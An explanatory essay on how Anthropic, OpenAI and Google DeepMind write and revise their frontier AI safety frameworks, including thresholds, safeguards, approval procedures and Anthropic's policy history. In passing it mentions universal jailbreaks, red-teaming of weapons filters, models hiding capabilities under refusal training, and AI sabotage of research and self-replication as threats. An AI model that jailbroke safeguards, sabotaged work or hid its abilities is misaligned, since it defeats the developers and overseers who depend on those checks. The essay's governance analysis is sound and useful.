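# How AI developers revise their own safety frameworks, and whether the law can hold them to one

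## What a safety framework is and what it would mean for one to bind

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it tests its models for, and which protective measures it will have in place before it proceeds with a model that has them. These frameworks cover extreme harms. The first version of Anthropic's framework, for example, covered harms directly caused by an AI model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023). Other policies cover biased answers, false statements and other everyday failings.

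Three companies that build some of the most capable AI models each publish a safety framework: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' frameworks. All twelve include terms on how the company will update the framework, but only eight include conditions under which it would stop developing a model.

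Companies use their power to update their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the policy's ninth version in under three years, and Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

### From test to decision

Suppose a developer has almost finished training Kestrel, an invented model that is much better at biology than its predecessor. The terms applied to it below come from real frameworks.

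Before any testing, the developer works out a threat model, a plausible route from the AI model to a severe harm. In this case, someone with an undergraduate degree in biology and no experts to ask uses Kestrel as a tutor in making a known pathogen. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI had a similar threshold in the version of its framework that METR compared, but it required the help to be meaningful relative to the tools available in 2021.

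The choice of baseline matters. If a developer compared Kestrel with other AI models on the market, the threshold would become harder to reach each time a competitor released a better model. Anthropic ruled out this approach in a 2023 footnote, writing that the danger from other companies' language models did not make the same danger acceptable in its own.

Nobody can test such a threshold directly, since that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon, so developers use indirect tests. METR reports that Anthropic ran trials of how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, checked whether it could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Testers also have to work hard to draw out a model's abilities, because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions can appear to lack knowledge it has. So in the first version of its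 framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to test copies tuned for the misuse in question and stripped of safeguards.

Models grow more capable as training goes on, so a developer that tests rarely may learn months late that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* of May 2024 aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute (a single measure that combines model size, data, computing power and better algorithms). The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still at least a factor of six short of the threshold. If a model with effective compute C triggers no warning, the threshold lies above 6C, and the next test, at 6C, comes before the model can cross it. On the same principle, the company added a test for every three months of fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. This approach assumes that testers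 can predict how ability grows with compute, which is a strong assumption. Anthropic dropped its own sixfold buffer in 2024 on the ground that the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure.

Suppose Kestrel trips the alarm because novices who use it get much further through a harmless practice protocol than novices with a search engine. The developer must then judge whether the model has crossed the threshold, and it has a stake in the answer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance, lists this conflict of interest among the justifications for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare them reached.

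If the developer does declare it, the next step is to apply safeguards. Some limit what users can get out of the model, such as training it to refuse, filtering questions and answers, restricting risky uses to vetted customers, and paying outsiders to look for ways around the defences. Others protect the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the two groups different deadlines in a worked example on biological weapons. The developer needs the security before it builds a model that could help make such weapons, and the restrictions on use before anyone, including its own staff, uses the model. If it cannot prevent misuse, it keeps the model out of use. If it cannot protect the weights, it secures them as well as it can and builds no more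 models of that kind until its security is good enough.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then have the final word on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it. OpenAI's first framework had an unusually clear rule for such decisions. The company would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards, and could develop further only those that scored high or lower with safeguards. Kestrel, which can help someone with introductory training in biology create a biological threat, scores high without safeguards. If safeguards bring the score down to medium, the developer may release it. Otherwise, the developer may keep working on it but may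 not release it. A model that enabled anyone to create a known biological threat would score critical without safeguards, and the developer would have to stop work on it unless safeguards lowered the score.

The first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework gave the company more discretion. If a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps, such as running a more precise test. A warning could therefore lead to another test without a pause.

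### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal in 2023. It addressed both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. A conditional rule might suit both groups. If tests found dangerous abilities, development would halt until protections caught up; otherwise it would continue. The rule depends on reliable tests, but METR conceded that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that would catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

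METR wanted a good policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Under accountability, it asked how a developer would ensure that changes to the policy did not happen in a "rushed or opaque way". It also saw that cautious developers might slow down while reckless ones pressed on, so it proposed an exception. A developer that found the risk from others' scaling unacceptably high, and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, might in some scenarios continue scaling, provided it told its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Later frameworks contain competitor clauses, which descend from this idea and make a developer's duties depend on what other developers do. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and wrote that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

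Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before the date on METR's post. In it, Anthropic credits ARC Evals and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the underlying design. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. The company expected its requirements for the next level to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024.

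Four days after that, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East pledged to follow the practice. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each undertook to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which it would regard a risk as intolerable. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep the risk below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. The companies reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly gave their reasons. In a UK government press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. By December 2025 there were twenty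 signatories, and METR found twelve published frameworks.

### Commitments, goals and recommendations

Some sentences in a framework bind the developer much more than others. A fair test of any sentence is what would happen if the developer did not follow it.

A commitment is firm if the developer would break its word by failing to meet it. The clearest example is Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to meet its own safety procedures. Even a trivial breach of such a commitment can count. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists as a shortfall an early round of tests that finished three days after the three-month limit. But a firm commitment is not necessarily a weighty one. In its current policy, Anthropic commits to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. That commitment is as firm as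 the one from 2023, but Anthropic can keep it without delaying any model.

A stated goal is something the developer says it will try to reach. Anthropic lists such goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one goal to build an in-house method for breaking through the company's own filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to do the same. Anthropic aimed to finish by 1 January 2027, said it had "moderate confidence", and finished on 6 October 2026. If it had missed the date, it would have owed the public an explanation, but it would not have been obliged to delay anything.

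Of the statements in a safety framework, recommendations to the whole industry bind the developer least. Anthropic's current policy has a table that lists the company's own plans beside what it thinks every leading developer should do. One row covers models that could stand in for the scarce specialists needed to design a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which would probably require security at around the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to give governments policy advice on the most worrying threats. The company writes that it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, so it would not break a commitment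 if it fell short of them.

The wording often leaves it unclear whether a sentence is a commitment or only a goal. Google DeepMind, for example, called its first framework "exploratory" and wrote that it was "aiming" to test at the intervals described above.

### Tightening, loosening and binding the pace

A revision is any change that a developer makes to the text of its own framework. It tightens the framework if the developer must now do more before development or release can proceed, and loosens it if the developer can do less. Raising a threshold loosens a framework, and so does replacing "we will" with "we aim to", even if every threshold stays the same. A longer framework is not necessarily tighter, because a company can add pages of reporting duties that all fall due after release. A single revision can also tighten some parts of a framework and loosen others. In October 2024, Anthropic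 added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but also lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six.

A framework binds a developer's pace when it makes the developer train or release a model later than it otherwise would have. Say Kestrel's release is due in June. If the safeguards are ready in April, the release goes ahead on time and the framework has not bound the pace, although the safeguards may make Kestrel much safer. If the safeguards take until September and the developer waits for them, the framework has delayed the release by three months. If the developer instead raises the threshold in May so that Kestrel falls below it, it can release Kestrel in June and still comply fully with its framework.

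Filters, better security and published risk reports can all reduce harm, so a framework that never delays anything may still be worth having. The pace of AI development is a separate issue, and it now worries some of the people who set it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that halting development was "infeasible and undesirable" but that developers needed to slow down enough to get through the coming period safely.

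It is hard to tell from outside whether a framework has bound the pace of development, because the definition compares what happened with what would have happened without the framework. Companies sometimes delay work when no framework requires it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and to improve its work on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. The delay was long by the industry's standards, but Amodei, the company's CEO, presented it as a voluntary precaution.

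It would also be a mistake to conclude from an on-time release that the framework did nothing. METR argued in 2023 that a framework commits a developer to succeed at protection if it wants to keep scaling, and Anthropic says its earlier policy worked as a "forcing function" of this kind. If Kestrel's engineers had started on the filters a year early because they saw the threshold coming, the June release would be a result of the framework. The release would look the same if the threshold were so high that no model was likely to reach it.

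Until recently, these frameworks were only voluntary promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but the developer sets the thresholds in it. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly undertake to define their own measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A developer in Kestrel's position in May therefore has a duty to follow its framework but can also rewrite it. The central question is whether such a rule can ever make the developer wait.

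## Who can change a framework, and how the change is announced

Whether Kestrel's developer could raise its threshold in May would depend on its own rules for revision. Strict rules might require someone outside the company to consent, require the developer to announce a change before it took effect, forbid any loosening, or make the developer wait, say, ninety days before relying on the new text to release a model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ a good deal in who has to agree to a revision, but none of their published procedures would stop a company from completing one within days.

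### Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy when its meaning is unclear. The chief executive and the officer make the final decision on whether a model may go ahead, so the people a strict threshold would hold up can also propose moving it. But the board must approve every change, however small.

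Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the Trust as an independent body of five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The Trust appointed its newest member, the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, in July 2026. Anthropic (2026) calls the Trust a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and notes that the trustees hold no equity in the company. The Trust's formal power comes from a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it can choose rises as the company reaches time and funding milestones.

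The Trust cannot veto a revision. The board must consult it but can ignore its advice. Under the same policy, if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because its models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report behind that decision. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers for these reports, and it can demand a review. It gained these two powers in an April 2026 revision. The board could remove all of these powers, because it only has to consult the Trust before revising the policy.

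The Trust has indirect influence, since it can replace directors who approve a revision it opposes. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the Trust will be able to elect a majority of the board by 2027. Directors may therefore listen to its objections. But replacing directors is a drastic response to a changed threshold, and it would come too late to stop a revision that took effect on the day the board approved it.

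Stockholders can also change the Trust's own powers. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a supermajority of them can do so without the trustees' consent. The article describes this as a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees, and adds that the required supermajority grows over time. The forum post cites the same provision as a reason to doubt the Trust's strength. The stockholders who can overrule the Trust have a financial interest in releasing new models.

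Anthropic commits to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect, and to recording the differences in a changelog. This commitment does not require advance notice. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic announced it.

Publication can still lead to corrections. Readers of version 3.0 found its threshold for automated AI research ambiguous, because it could have meant either that AI was improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic settled on the first meaning in version 3.1, just over five weeks later. But readers could comment only after the policy was in force.

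The company commits only to keeping the current version on its website, but in May 2026 its archive there also held every earlier version. It had redlines, which are copies that mark each change, for four of the seven revisions up to then, but not for version 3.0. The changelog describes that version only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a post explaining it, whereas the entry for version 3.4 describes five separate changes. Outsiders therefore get the least help in seeing what changed in the largest revision, although a redline of a complete rewrite might not have helped them much.

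Some changes never go through this procedure. Under its first policy, Anthropic replaced the tasks the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy. It later acknowledged that the policy could be read as requiring a revision first, but maintained that the new tests were better. A company can change more without a revision if its policy is less specific. Anthropic can also change the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap without revising the policy, which names no one who must approve such a change. But it keeps an archive of former goals with their original wording and dates, so outsiders can compare a finished or altered goal with the original.

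About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could find that the board had never approved a revision, but does not assess whether a properly approved revision was a good idea.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has two relevant documents, each with its own procedure. OpenAI does not specify who may propose a change to the better-known one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff from across the company, reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or their designee, then decides.

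OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has little independence from the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve renewable one-year terms. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster".

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of OpenAI's board, oversees leadership. It can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI handles revisions through the same process as its other decisions under the framework, so the board could undo one. Unlike at Anthropic, however, a revision can take effect without the board's approval.

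This procedure matters most for the framework's strictest rule. If a model reaches the critical level in any of three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement), OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The company would therefore write the standard that lets development continue, and its chief executive would have the final say on the text unless the board stepped in.

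The framework contains no deadline for publishing a revision and no promise to keep old versions available. In practice, OpenAI has been open about its changes. It published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, the same date that appears on version 2, which lists twelve main changes.

OpenAI published the second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. The company names it as the framework that SB 53 requires, and it also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI needs under the EU Code of Practice. Those who may propose updates include the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel and executive leadership. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and determines which updates the document needs.

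OpenAI sends material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for OpenAI's compliance with the EU code. Both receive them "for oversight", which leaves unclear whether either can block an update. OpenAI does not say who gives final approval, even though the passage is headed "Update and approval process". It also does not define which updates are material.

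OpenAI promises to publish the changes, and its reasons for material ones, within 30 days of the update. The public may learn of a change a month after it takes effect. Under this procedure, Kestrel's developer could raise the threshold on 1 June, release the model on 10 June and publish the change on 1 July, unless a law required earlier notice.

The 30-day promise does not cover the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. However, the Preparedness Framework shares some thresholds with the legal document, including the one for helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI also commits to keeping the legal document up to date with its internal policies, so if it raised a shared threshold in the Preparedness Framework, it should make and publish a matching change in the legal document.

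### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind gives the least detail. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it properly. The company may then change the risks the framework covers, its thresholds, its tests or its safeguards. The "appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the new version.

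Google does not name these bodies or say whether they can reject a revision. It also does not say who proposes changes or set a deadline for publishing them. The company may well have detailed internal rules, since it refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but outsiders have not seen those rules and cannot tell whether Google has followed them.

The record of past versions is better. The four versions came out seven to nine months apart, and the latest one links to the other three. It describes only its own changes, though, so anyone who wants to know what changed in earlier revisions has to compare the texts.

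Google can also change its alert thresholds, which serve as early warnings, without revising the framework. When a model triggers an alert, staff assess how close it is to the capability threshold. If they judge that it is still far off and its risks are acceptable, they may reset the alert threshold. This is sensible when an alert has gone off too early, but Google is judging its own model.

### Restraints on a revision

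| Document | Who proposes | Who approves | Who else has a role | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust | On or before the effective date |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Unspecified | Chief executive or designate | Safety Advisory Group recommends; board can reverse | No deadline |
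| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Senior staff or the Safety Advisory Group | Unspecified | Two boards or their committees see material updates | Within 30 days after a material update |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unnamed governance bodies review | No deadline |

None of the three companies needs an outside body's consent to revise its framework. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest to such a body, since its members are independent of management and investors, but it can only advise. Anthropic also requires board approval, which is still a stronger check than any the other two companies spell out, because the chief executive has to persuade the directors before a change takes effect.

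The developers also don't have to announce changes in advance, but Anthropic must publish a new policy by the time it takes effect, so its staff and critics can see which rules apply when it releases a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make no such promise in the documents compared here.

All three companies can loosen a framework by the same procedure they use to tighten it. Anthropic does promise to keep its protections against help with known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It also says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a Roadmap goal simply because the company cannot reach it. Only the first promise is firm, but the board could delete either one in the next revision.

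None of the companies requires a waiting period before a change takes effect, even for a model already in testing. Under Anthropic's procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose a higher threshold for a model like Kestrel on Monday. The board could consult the Trust and approve the change on Tuesday, and the company could publish the new policy and release the model under it on Wednesday.

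## How Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. Several revisions only adjusted a definition or a reporting duty. Two others matter more for the pace of development. Version 2.2 narrowed a security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied it, and version 3.0 withdrew the commitment to pause.

### AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause

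Anthropic built the first version around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, such as a model that gave information about biological weapons but too unreliably to be of practical use. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at this level. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4, though it offered some guesses.

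Each level required containment measures before the company trained a model at that level, and deployment measures before anyone used it. At ASL-3, containment meant security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states could do so only at significant expense. The company could deploy the model only if leading experts had spent at least many dozens of hours on each topic without getting it to give help with causing a catastrophe.

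The commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" followed from this structure. If a test gave a warning before the containment measures were ready, training would stop while staff analysed the risk. If the test was too cautious, the company would write a better one and revise the policy before it continued. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and put containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

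Anthropic called this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its own policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

### Looser rules and a heavier burden of proof

In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and kept it for sets of safeguards. A list of capability thresholds now determined when each set applied. The company also stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required staff to make the case that a model was far enough from every threshold. Anthropic tightened the policy in version 2.1, writing that if staff could not make that case, including when a test was inconclusive, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

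Other parts of version 2.0 loosened the policy. The ability to self-replicate no longer triggered ASL-3 safeguards automatically. It became a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that self-replication at the level it had first chosen needed ASL-3. The company also replaced the detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. For example, it replaced the minimum number of expert hours with a requirement to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently.

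Anthropic had just reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls, among them the tests that finished three days late. In three cases it responded by relaxing the rule: it doubled the interval between rounds of tests, stopped listing autonomy tasks and dropped the sixfold buffer. In the fourth case, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step, and Anthropic began to track such gaps. It judged that none of the shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking. It may well have been right about the three-day delay, but it made the policy easier to comply with partly by loosening the requirements.

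Version 2.1, of March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the threshold for AI research in two. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It reached the upper one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company put a number on this. It estimated that leading models' effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024:

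4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

A model would cross the upper threshold if the world's most capable model was on course for two years of such growth in one year. At 35-fold a year, that is roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The company would then need at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop states from stealing the model's weights.

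In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its 2023 commitment to define each safety level before training models at the level below, which was meant to ensure that it never approached a danger without rules for it. It committed instead only to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards, arguing that thresholds did not fall naturally into discrete levels. When it first applied ASL-3, within about two months, it had written thresholds that would call for ASL-4 but had not worked out the ASL-4 safeguards. By its own account, the higher levels were still largely undefined when it published version 3.0.

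### The security change of May 2025

Version 2.2, which revised the ASL-3 standard, took effect on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic still held all its models to ASL-2. The company first activated ASL-3 safeguards later that month, at most seventeen days after the revision.

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to protect its weights against most attackers, including activists, criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies. Even before version 2.2, it excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and around ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. The standard covers the company's own employees, subject to a footnote that Anthropic changed in version 2.2. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk"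 and excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider compromised by a state.

The new definitions in version 2.2 classify insiders by access rather than skill, which made the exclusion wider than it sounds. A basic insider has no access, even temporary, to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. An engineer who works on those systems every day therefore counts as sophisticated even without knowing anything about espionage, and the standard no longer obliged Anthropic to guard against theft by that engineer.

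Anthropic gave separate reasons for the two kinds of model that needed ASL-3 security. With models that help novices make weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would gain access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards for all kinds of requests, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. With models that automate AI research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

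The first reason is incomplete because a single employee who published the weights would give a model without safeguards to everyone with the hardware to run it. Such a leak is less likely because few employees could do it, but it would be no less harmful. Anthropic may still be right that jailbreaks are the more likely route, and it kept its protections against outside thieves.

On its website, Anthropic called version 2.2 a "minor revision". Few words changed, but the standard no longer required protection against the people best placed to steal the model weights. Anthropic did not say in its changelog whether it could have met the old wording in time for the release. If it could have, the revision did not affect the release date. Otherwise, this is a real example of what Kestrel's developer was tempted to do in May, except that Anthropic lowered the safeguard rather than changing the threshold.

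### What replaced the pause in version 3.0

By version 2.2, Anthropic already had more ways to avoid a pause than in 2023. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those measures fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic had dropped its promise about finances and now promised only to prepare "internal stakeholders" for possible pauses.

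Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires the company to delay development in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors' position. In all other cases, the company must publish an explanation of whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The old policy allowed a model to go ahead only if safeguards kept its risks at an acceptable level, whereas Anthropic can now go ahead with a model that it openly describes as posing a significant risk.

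The threshold for faster AI research shows the difference most clearly, because Anthropic at first kept nearly the same definition, a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for such a model. Version 3.0 instead recommended that the whole industry have security against thieves backed by leading states. Anthropic's own plan was to fund unconventional security research, keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish reports with outside review. A company could complete all of these substantial measures and still have weights that a state could steal.

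Version 3.0 removed the lower research threshold, which a model reached if it could replace an entry-level researcher. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from such a model's possible misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Under version 3.0, it discusses those risks in regular reports, whether or not a model can replace a researcher. The new duty covers more models, but Anthropic can fulfil it even if it reports that the risk is high.

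These Risk Reports are the main addition. In each one, Anthropic must publish its evidence on what its models can do, describe its safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. It must also say whether it meets its recommendations to the industry and list any Roadmap goals it has missed. Anthropic must maintain the safeguards a report describes or disclose that they have changed.

An outside expert must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for AI research, and leaves out so much that a public reader could not judge its conclusions. The reviewer then sees an almost complete version and is asked to publish an assessment within 30 days. Staff at the reviewing organisation who take part in the review, and their managers, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. When Anthropic announced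 version 3.0, none of its models required such a review, though it was running trials of the process. The policy does not require Anthropic to wait for the reviewer's assessment before releasing a model.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap has no such conditions, but it also has less force. Some of its goals describe an activity rather than a result. By April 2026, Anthropic had met the goal of launching its unconventional security projects and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects.

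Anthropic's retreat in version 3.0 concerned safeguards for more capable models, most of which it had not yet built. It did not lower its existing safeguards against help with known chemical and biological weapons. The new list of thresholds is also shorter. It omits radiological and nuclear weapons, which the old list covered. Version 2.2 also committed the company to keep assessing whether its models could automate sophisticated cyberattacks, and the new list has no entry for that either. Anthropic can still cover these dangers in a Risk Report, but the policy does not require it to, and its announcement of version 3.0 does not explain the omissions.

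### Anthropic's case for the rewrite

Anthropic wrote that it had hoped the original policy would force its own staff to build safeguards in time, and that other companies would copy it. It had also hoped that everyone could agree a danger had arrived when a model reached a capability threshold, and that by the time models reached the highest levels, governments would be helping with safeguards that no company could manage alone.

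Anthropic says the first two hopes came true. To meet the ASL-3 standard, its staff built filters that screen questions and answers for content about weapons, and found they could do so at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers later drew on the idea.

Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed the policy's thresholds. Its models began passing most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The threshold for AI research raised a similar problem. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude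 Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but said that this capability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Anthropic was also disappointed in governments, writing that policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States. It might also be impossible for one company to meet the requirements of the old policy's highest levels. In a report Anthropic cited, RAND judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if one developer paused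 alone, the least careful developers could set the pace.

The ambiguity of the thresholds explains less of the revision than it seems to. The old policy already required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards in uncertain cases, and Anthropic did so in biology. Ambiguous results were poor evidence for persuading a government to act, but Anthropic could still use the thresholds as an internal rule.

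The stronger argument is that the higher levels are difficult to meet. Under the old rule, a company that cannot rule out a danger or build the safeguards it requires has to pause for an unknown length of time. Anthropic had good reason to expect to be in that position, but it had written the 2023 policy to require a pause in exactly that case. The argument therefore gives a reason to no longer want the rule, but it does not show that the rule had failed. The RAND example is also less decisive than it looks, because RAND called its fifth and highest level of security impossible for now, while version 3.0 recommends roughly the fourth for the models in question.

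### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Well before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, some readers doubted the company would honor it. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter on the post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* noted that people took the company's statements to mean it would pause until its safety measures were good enough for more powerful models. The commenter thought Anthropic was unlikely to do so, even if its exact words were technically true.

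On the day Anthropic released version 3.0, someone from the company defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer expected some people to be upset. They argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had always included a warning that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. They conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

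The first half of that defence is correct. The board could approve changes from the start, so Anthropic broke no procedural rule by making one. The second half fits later versions of the policy better than the 2023 version. In 2023, Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental. It could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. That is a much narrower exception than a warning about rivals with weaker policies, and Anthropic said it would then consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

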